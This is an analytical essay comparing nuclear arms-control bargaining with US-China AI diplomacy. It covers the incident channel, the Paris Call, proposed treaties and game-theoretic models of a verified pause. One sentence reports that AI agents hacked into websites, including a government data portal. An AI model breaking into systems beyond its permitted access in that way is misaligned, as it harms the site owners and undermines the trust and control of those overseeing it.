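In 1994 North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon, a plant for extracting plutonium from its spent fuel, and two much larger reactors under construction. That October it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States. Under the agreement, it froze all of these facilities under international inspection and promised to dismantle them later. In return, the United States agreed to arrange for 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and, by a target date of 2003, two modern power reactors that were less suited to making bombs.

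The two sides' obligations alternated. North Korea had to account for the plutonium it had already made before it received the key parts of the new reactors, and it would finish dismantling the old ones when the new ones were complete. Critics objected that the deal rewarded North Korea for breaking its earlier commitments and left perhaps one or two bombs' worth of plutonium unaccounted for for years. But the freeze on plutonium held for eight years. If North Korea had finished the larger reactors, they could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

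Both sides fell behind on the rest. Oil deliveries were sometimes late, and builders poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002. North Korea had been secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb that the freeze did not cover. American officials confronted North Korea that October and said it had admitted the programme, which North Korea later denied. The United States and its partners stopped delivering oil. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted the small reactor and announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2003 it began extracting plutonium from 8,000 stored fuel rods, which held enough for about five bombs. It carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006.

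The American government had strong evidence of cheating and did not want to reward it. But the uranium programme was probably still years from producing a bomb, while North Korea could use the fuel rods within months. The United States stopped the oil to punish the uranium breach, and so put at risk the plutonium freeze, which was limiting the more immediate danger. The government might have kept the freeze going while it argued about uranium, though nobody knows whether North Korea would have agreed.

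### Hanoi, 2019

By 2019 North Korea had tested six nuclear devices and missiles that could probably reach the United States. President Trump and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, met in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February, eight months after their first summit, in Singapore, and left without an agreement.

The two governments gave different accounts of what happened. Trump said at a press conference that North Korea would give up Yongbyon but wanted the sanctions lifted "in their entirety" (The White House, *Remarks by President Trump in Press Conference*, 2019). Ri Yong Ho, the North Korean foreign minister, denied this a few hours later. He said his government had asked for relief from only five of 11 sets of UN sanctions, those from 2016 and 2017 that hurt the economy (WNYC, *North Korea Offers Its Own Version Of Summit Collapse*, 2019). According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump-Kim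 Summit Ends With No Deal*, North Korea offered to permanently dismantle all the facilities at Yongbyon that produce nuclear material, in front of American experts, but Ri said the United States demanded one more measure. PBS's *North Korean foreign minister disputes Trump's account of Hanoi summit breakdown* reports that North Korea was also ready to promise in writing to permanently end nuclear and long-range missile tests.

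The two accounts may describe the same offer. The five sets of sanctions included most of the measures that did serious economic damage, so lifting them would have removed most of the pressure.

Trump and his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, gave several reasons for refusing. Yongbyon was not North Korea's only production site, and Trump confirmed to a reporter that the United States knew of a second enrichment plant. Closing Yongbyon would also leave the missiles and warheads in place, and North Korea had not agreed to declare what it had. The sides also disagreed about the order of the steps. Trump said he would be giving up leverage that had taken a long time to build. He also said papers had been ready to sign, but that he would "much rather do it right than do it fast." The Congressional Research Service's *The February 2019 Trump-Kim Hanoi Summit* lists inspections among the open questions,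 because the American response to Ri's offer of access to Yongbyon was unknown.

The United States had good reason to refuse those terms. It would have given up most of its economic pressure in return for one site, while North Korea kept its bombs and another plant for making more. After 2002, American officials also had reason to worry about a deal that limited one route to a bomb and left another open. At the press conference, a questioner reminded Trump that Reagan had walked away at Reykjavik and later got a better deal.

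But the comparison with Reykjavik was weak, even on what officials knew at the time. Gorbachev had economic reasons to come back with a better offer, whereas North Korea in 2019 was still adding to its arsenal, as another reporter told Trump. The United States also relied on China to keep up economic pressure on North Korea while each side waited for the other to concede, since by Trump's own figure 93 percent of the goods entering North Korea came through China.

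A smaller exchange might have met the main American objection. The United States could have suspended one or two sets of sanctions, with a provision to restore them automatically, while North Korea closed as much of Yongbyon as it would agree to in return and opened that part to inspection. Trump said he had considered several options and rejected them all, but he did not describe them.

North Korea has not made a better offer since. Working-level talks in Stockholm broke down within a day in October 2019. North Korea resumed short-range missile tests in May 2019 and intercontinental missile tests in 2022, though it has not carried out a nuclear test since 2017. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions, which weakened the leverage Trump had wanted to keep.

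The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had 20 to 30 warheads at the start of 2019. By January 2025 its estimate was about 50, with enough material for up to 40 more. Both figures are rough, because outsiders can't inspect the plants. If Yongbyon supplied half the material for the added warheads, closing it in 2019 would have meant about 10 to 15 fewer, which would have been a useful limit but not disarmament. The growth since 2019 doesn't prove that the deal would have lasted, since North Korea could have taken the sanctions relief and expanded production elsewhere.

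Trump was therefore reasonable to refuse the offer as it stood. But like Baruch, he was wrong to hold out without proposing a smaller deal that could slow the other side's programme in the meantime.

### Justified refusal or stalling?

Holding out is more likely to be justified when:

- the danger stays about the same until the full limit, even after allowing for doubt about where the threshold lies;
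- the deal requires one side to give up something it cannot recover before the other has done anything it can check;
- the other side has a specific reason to need a deal more next year than it does now;
- the government that refuses makes a counter-offer with a different order of steps or a smaller exchange.

It is more likely to be stalling when:

- the government demands something the other side cannot deliver, as the United States did when it asked Russia to bring China into arms talks;
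- its demands grow whenever the other side accepts one;
- its officials cannot name any terms short of a full settlement that they would accept;
- it keeps building the weapon at full speed and rejects even a short mutual pause;
- its case for waiting depends on a slow estimate of the rival's progress that its own experts dispute.

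## Partial and comprehensive agreements on artificial intelligence

Governments have reached only partial agreements on artificial intelligence, and none of these limits how capable a system anyone may build. Researchers have proposed comprehensive agreements that would set such a limit. These would need both the United States and China to take part, and the two governments are not negotiating one.

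### What the United States and China have agreed

When Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, he and Trump set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and promised a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. China announced the same two points, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

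The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI had admitted that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche said that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

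Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments have not said which incidents count or what they would tell each other. It is also unclear who would answer at each end. A government that reports an incident reveals something about what its companies' systems can do, so without an agreed list of incidents to report, each side will be tempted to report only what the other already knows.

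Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had worked on the channel before the summit. On 10 November he said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government put the agreement in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua reported Xi saying more generally that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under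 human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

Bessent described two different limits, one on any military decision and one on major actions. The first would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to attack. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The two governments also still have to decide how much a human must do. An officer who approves a hundred machine-chosen targets an hour is involved in every decision but has very little control. Meanwhile, the US military is expanding its use of AI and drones under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) says the administration announced the command on 30 September.

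### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, although Bessent attended the meeting.

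ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments. The signatories promised to develop a common way to evaluate advanced models, looking especially at cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of human control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository and warn each other of serious incidents. Developers will let qualified outsiders test their models and will build in ways to shut them down. Governments will set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders.

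The text is not binding. The French presidency's statement gave no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

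The Paris Call started with willing participants, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended, and remains open to others. Its membership is stronger than it looks from the list of countries, because two of the leading American developers signed even though their government did not. But a company can leave a voluntary pledge whenever a rival that hasn't signed pulls ahead. The commitment to outside testing is probably the most useful to later negotiators, because any limit on capabilities would need agreed ways to measure them.

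### Refusals to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they agreed.

After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was at least a year behind (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November he softened a little, saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd reports, but not if these would destroy trillions of dollars of value. VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

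China's response was less direct. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered the calls for a slowdown by condemning "confrontation and vicious competition" and supporting open development. Guo rebuffed the calls but did not say what China would do if the United States offered to slow down too. Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) explains that Amodei had also asked the American government, in his essay, to keep advanced chips from China. The state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". A slowdown combined with chip controls gives China a reason to object similar to the one Reagan gave against a nuclear freeze, which he said would lock in a Soviet lead.

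### Two comprehensive proposals

The Technical Governance Team at MIRI has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would require a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities until developers could continue safely. People could keep using existing systems.

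The draft mainly limits training, the computation that produces a model. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and would ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be legal but monitored. The draft would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

Verification would have to come in stages, because inspectors cannot check how chips are used until they know where the chips are. Members would first find their AI chips and move any cluster more powerful than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to declared sites. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and check how the declared clusters were being used. The research ban would be harder to police, and the proposal relies partly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

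The team accepts that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. It has separately urged them to build an "off switch" first, meaning the legal and technical ability to halt dangerous development if they later decide to. This partial step would shorten the time between deciding on a halt and carrying it out. The team also warns that new methods of building AI could make its draft less effective, so waiting has a drawback even for people who want everything settled in a single agreement.

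Plan A, by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, allows more time. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters. Researchers would have to work openly.

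Both proposals have comprehensive aims, but they leave for later the decision about when and how to restart. By the strict definition, Plan A's pause is an interim agreement.

Critics doubt that the two governments would agree to anything like this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Both governments' statements support that forecast, though those statements give little indication of what would happen after a serious accident.

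Other critics think restraint would do harm. Bessent argues that dangerous cyberattacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American companies to stay ahead. This is a strong argument against one country slowing down alone, which could increase the danger if a less cautious rival took the lead. It is weaker against a mutual pause that inspectors could verify, because both sides would stop. Another objection is that government controls would mainly protect the profits of established companies. A treaty that let existing systems stay on sale while banning better ones could well have that effect, whether or not it improved safety.

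### Why a pause gets harder to police

In Gan's model of a pause, the follower at first makes 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader and the rest through its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn as it closes the gap, so it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months during the pause and that this doubles each country's research capacity every year. The later a secret programme starts, the less time it needs to catch up.

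Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time, the cheat gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If monitoring catches the cheat in time, the rival ends its own pause and both get 1.0. If the chance of being caught in time is p, cheating has an expected payoff of 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p), which is no better than keeping the pause once p reaches 32 percent.

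Monitoring has to reach that 32 percent before the follower catches up. With less time, it has to find violations faster, which costs more.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

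The pause is worthwhile as long as the value in the last column is above 1.0, which is the payoff from racing. That value falls to 1.0 at month 18.9. Changing one input at a time shifts that date substantially.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | At least 31.8 |
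| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has the leader's computing power and learns nothing from it | Never starts |

Matching safety research helps because it makes the pause itself safer. Gan assumes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both sides comply, and matched research lowers it to 6.8 percent. Both countries then have more to lose by cheating and are willing to pay more for monitoring. This result uses the original monitoring cost, while the next row halves that cost without matching the research. At half the cost, the model stops applying at month 31.8 because the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up, so that month does not mark a breakdown in cooperation.

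These results are a problem for negotiators looking for issues to trade. The United States could offer to relax its chip controls in return for China's agreement to a pause, but more chips would help China catch up faster. In the example, a follower six months behind would catch up in only 4.4 months if it had the leader's computing power. At the original monitoring cost, a pause with a follower that had this much computing power could begin only if the leader were at least 11.6 months ahead. The lead of at least a year that Trump claims would just meet that condition, but the six months Gan gives would not.

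A more dangerous race can also make the pause harder to sustain. If racing carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's simulation, a country that catches its rival cheating may prefer to stay paused. The threat to resume racing is then not credible, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research eventually reduces the danger enough to make the threat credible, but in this version of the simulation the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

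All these dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration, with no data to estimate them. The model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. It includes the cost of running the monitoring but omits the security risk in Coe and Vaynman's model, that inspectors may expose secrets an attacker could use. It also treats overtaking the frozen leader as decisive. But in one simulated breakout, the leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced stage first, so the cheater would gain only if a temporary lead were useful in itself.

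Even a rival that has been deterred could miscalculate and cheat. Monitoring that catches 32 percent of attempts in time lets the other 68 percent succeed, so it works only because governments weigh the risk and decide not to try. A government that wanted a better chance of stopping a breakout would have to pay for more monitoring.

The pause in the example begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering. Plan A's pause would begin later and last 60 months, so the example's dates do not apply to it directly. Its negotiators would still face the same problem unless they also limited the growth of computing power.

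### When rivals slow down without a treaty

Inspections may be unnecessary if each side can see what the other is doing and fears the same disaster. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change their speed of development at any time, from a complete pause to a full race. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, more slowly than a racing firm advances. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the danger may grow as the firm gets further above it.

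A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, but if both firms advance equally, both gain. Suppose two firms are at the safety threshold, which rises half as fast as the firms advance when they race. Their profits grow by 6 percent a year if they race and by 3 percent if they keep pace with the threshold, and they discount the future at 10 percent a year. Keeping pace is then worth 1/(0.10 − 0.03), or about 14.3, times their current annual profits.

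If racing brings a constant 2 percent yearly chance of disaster, it is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.06 + 0.02), or 16.7 times current profits, so the firms race. At 5 percent, racing is worth 11.1 times current profits, and both firms prefer to keep pace. They are indifferent at 3 percent. These numbers are invented, but the comparison comes from the model.

Mutual restraint can last because each firm can see if the other speeds up and respond immediately. A firm that exceeds the safe pace therefore gains almost no lead and starts a race that leaves both worse off.

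When the danger is moderate, racing and keeping pace are both stable outcomes, because each firm does what it expects the other to do. When the danger is high enough, racing is no longer stable, because a firm in the lead would rather stop and wait even if its rival kept going. Restraint is easier to sustain if safety research is faster, the danger is greater or the firms are more patient, but faster safety research alone never rules out a race.

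Talks could make the most difference in the middle range. They cannot force anyone to slow down, but if two rivals are racing mainly because each expects the other to, talks might change those expectations. Trump's repeated statement that whoever wins the AI race "wins" reinforces them.

Hidden capabilities make this kind of restraint harder. AI companies often use their best models internally for some time before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a firm's new capabilities become visible to its rival and start to produce profits and risk. In the example, a firm that raced secretly for six months while its rival kept pace with safety would build a lead worth three months of racing. A longer delay allows a bigger lead, which strengthens the temptation to race. An agreement to disclose internal capabilities could therefore help even if it didn't limit them.

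Emery-Xu and colleagues found that disclosure can instead make a close race more dangerous. In their model, states decide once how much safety to give up, while these firms can keep adjusting to each other. Disclosure is more likely to help governments that still have time to respond to what they learn.

The model may not apply to the United States and China, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might. The firms in the model care only about profits, while governments also care about military power, which could make a lead more valuable to them. But governments should care more than firms do about harm to the public. In the model, both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is. Nobody knows this for real AI systems, so two cautious rivals could keep to a pace they believed was safe and still be in danger.

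### Computing limits and better algorithms

Negotiators may prefer to limit computing power because inspectors can count chips, just as satellites could count missile launchers. But developers can also improve their models by finding better algorithms, which get better results from the same amount of computation.

Gan compares two ways to slow a follower. Halving the growth in its research capacity, as limits on chips might, lengthens the time it needs to catch up with a halted leader from 12 months to 13.3 months. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader, as better protection of algorithms might, lengthens that time to 14.9 months. In this example, a limit on chips alone would still let the follower learn from the leader, which is its main source of early progress.

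The MIRI team's limit of 10²⁴ operations would become less strict as algorithms improved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, after a little over two and a half years, a run at the limit would match a present-day run a hundred times larger.

It is harder to say how much of this would be substitution, because companies already have strong reasons to improve their algorithms. Much of the progress would happen without a limit on computing power, like the growth in American warheads after 1972, though a limit would strengthen those reasons. If effort spent on algorithms added twice as much danger as the same effort spent on computing power, the limit would increase the total danger if more than half of the effort it freed moved to algorithms.

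Researchers need chips to test their ideas for new algorithms, so algorithms and computing power are not separate activities as cruisers and battleships were. A limit on the total computing power available for research would slow both. A limit on the size of a single training run would be easier to get around, because companies could still use the rest of their chips for experiments.

The MIRI draft would ban the research itself to try to close the gap. This brings back the problem of inspections that reveal too much. An inspector can count chips without learning how a model works, but would have to read researchers' code and notes to tell whether they were improving an algorithm. Countries might refuse that access even if they both wanted the ban.

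Limiting capabilities directly would cover both routes. Negotiators would need tests that developers could not easily manipulate, and a plan for models found to exceed the limit only after training. They could combine the approaches by setting a limit on computing power, lowering it on a fixed schedule as algorithms improve, and testing the most capable models that remain legal.

### The break-even rule for the channel and the pause

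The incident channel and a verified pause affect the break-even rule in different ways. Suppose that without either one, AI has a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, and the two governments have a 0.5 percent chance each year of reaching a full settlement, since they are not negotiating one. There is then an 89 percent chance that disaster comes first. All the numbers here and in the table are invented to show what the answer depends on, and nobody has measured the real danger.

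Suppose also that a tenth of the danger comes from incidents that one government mistakes for an attack, and that the channel prevents half of those disasters. The channel then lowers the danger from 4 to 3.8 percent a year. Assume that the pause halves the danger while it lasts, and that the parties then return to where they would have been without it. As in the earlier formula for a deal that collapses, the pause's chance of ending stays constant while it lasts.

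| | Danger per year | Progress per year | Chance that disaster comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 4% | 0.5% | 89% |
| Channel, talks no faster | 3.8% | 0.5% | 88% |
| Channel, progress doubles | 3.8% | 1% | 79% |
| 19-month pause, talks no faster | 2% | 0.5% | 89% |
| 19-month pause, much faster talks | 2% | 10% | 77% |
| 19-month pause, talks no faster, later danger halved by safety research | 2% | 0.5% | 80% |
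| Five-year pause, much faster talks | 2% | 10% | 62% |

Under the rule, the channel is worth having unless it slows progress towards a full settlement by more than 5 percent. It probably passes, because it costs little and neither side gives up any capability for it. The main risk is that leaders might become complacent and point to the channel as proof that they have dealt with the problem, but progress is already so slow that there is little to lose. Most of the potential benefit comes from making further talks more likely, for example by giving officials practice in exchanging sensitive information. It is unknown whether the channel will do that, or how much of the danger comes from misunderstandings.

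A pause could remove much more of the danger while it lasts. But a short pause that accomplished nothing else would barely change the long-run chance of disaster, because the danger would return when the pause ended. The value of a short pause depends on whether governments use the time to negotiate and whether researchers use it to make later systems safer.

The second benefit is uncertain. In Gan's simulations, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent if the first country to reach the most advanced stage also ends the danger from its rival's programme. If the rival's programme runs to completion anyway, the same pause lowers the chance only from 99 to 79 percent. No one knows which assumption is more realistic, or how much a month of research would improve safety.

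A pause could also leave the parties worse off if it collapsed. Both countries would have many more chips than when the pause began, so the race that followed could be faster. Negotiators would need to plan the restart when negotiating the pause, including limits on how quickly either side could start using those chips.

Before committing themselves, governments could get a first estimate of what monitoring costs and how long it takes to work. American and Chinese inspectors could try counting chips at a few civilian data centres and see whether they could detect a training run that their hosts had hidden. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could also take the smaller step of agreeing which incidents to report and who should receive the reports.
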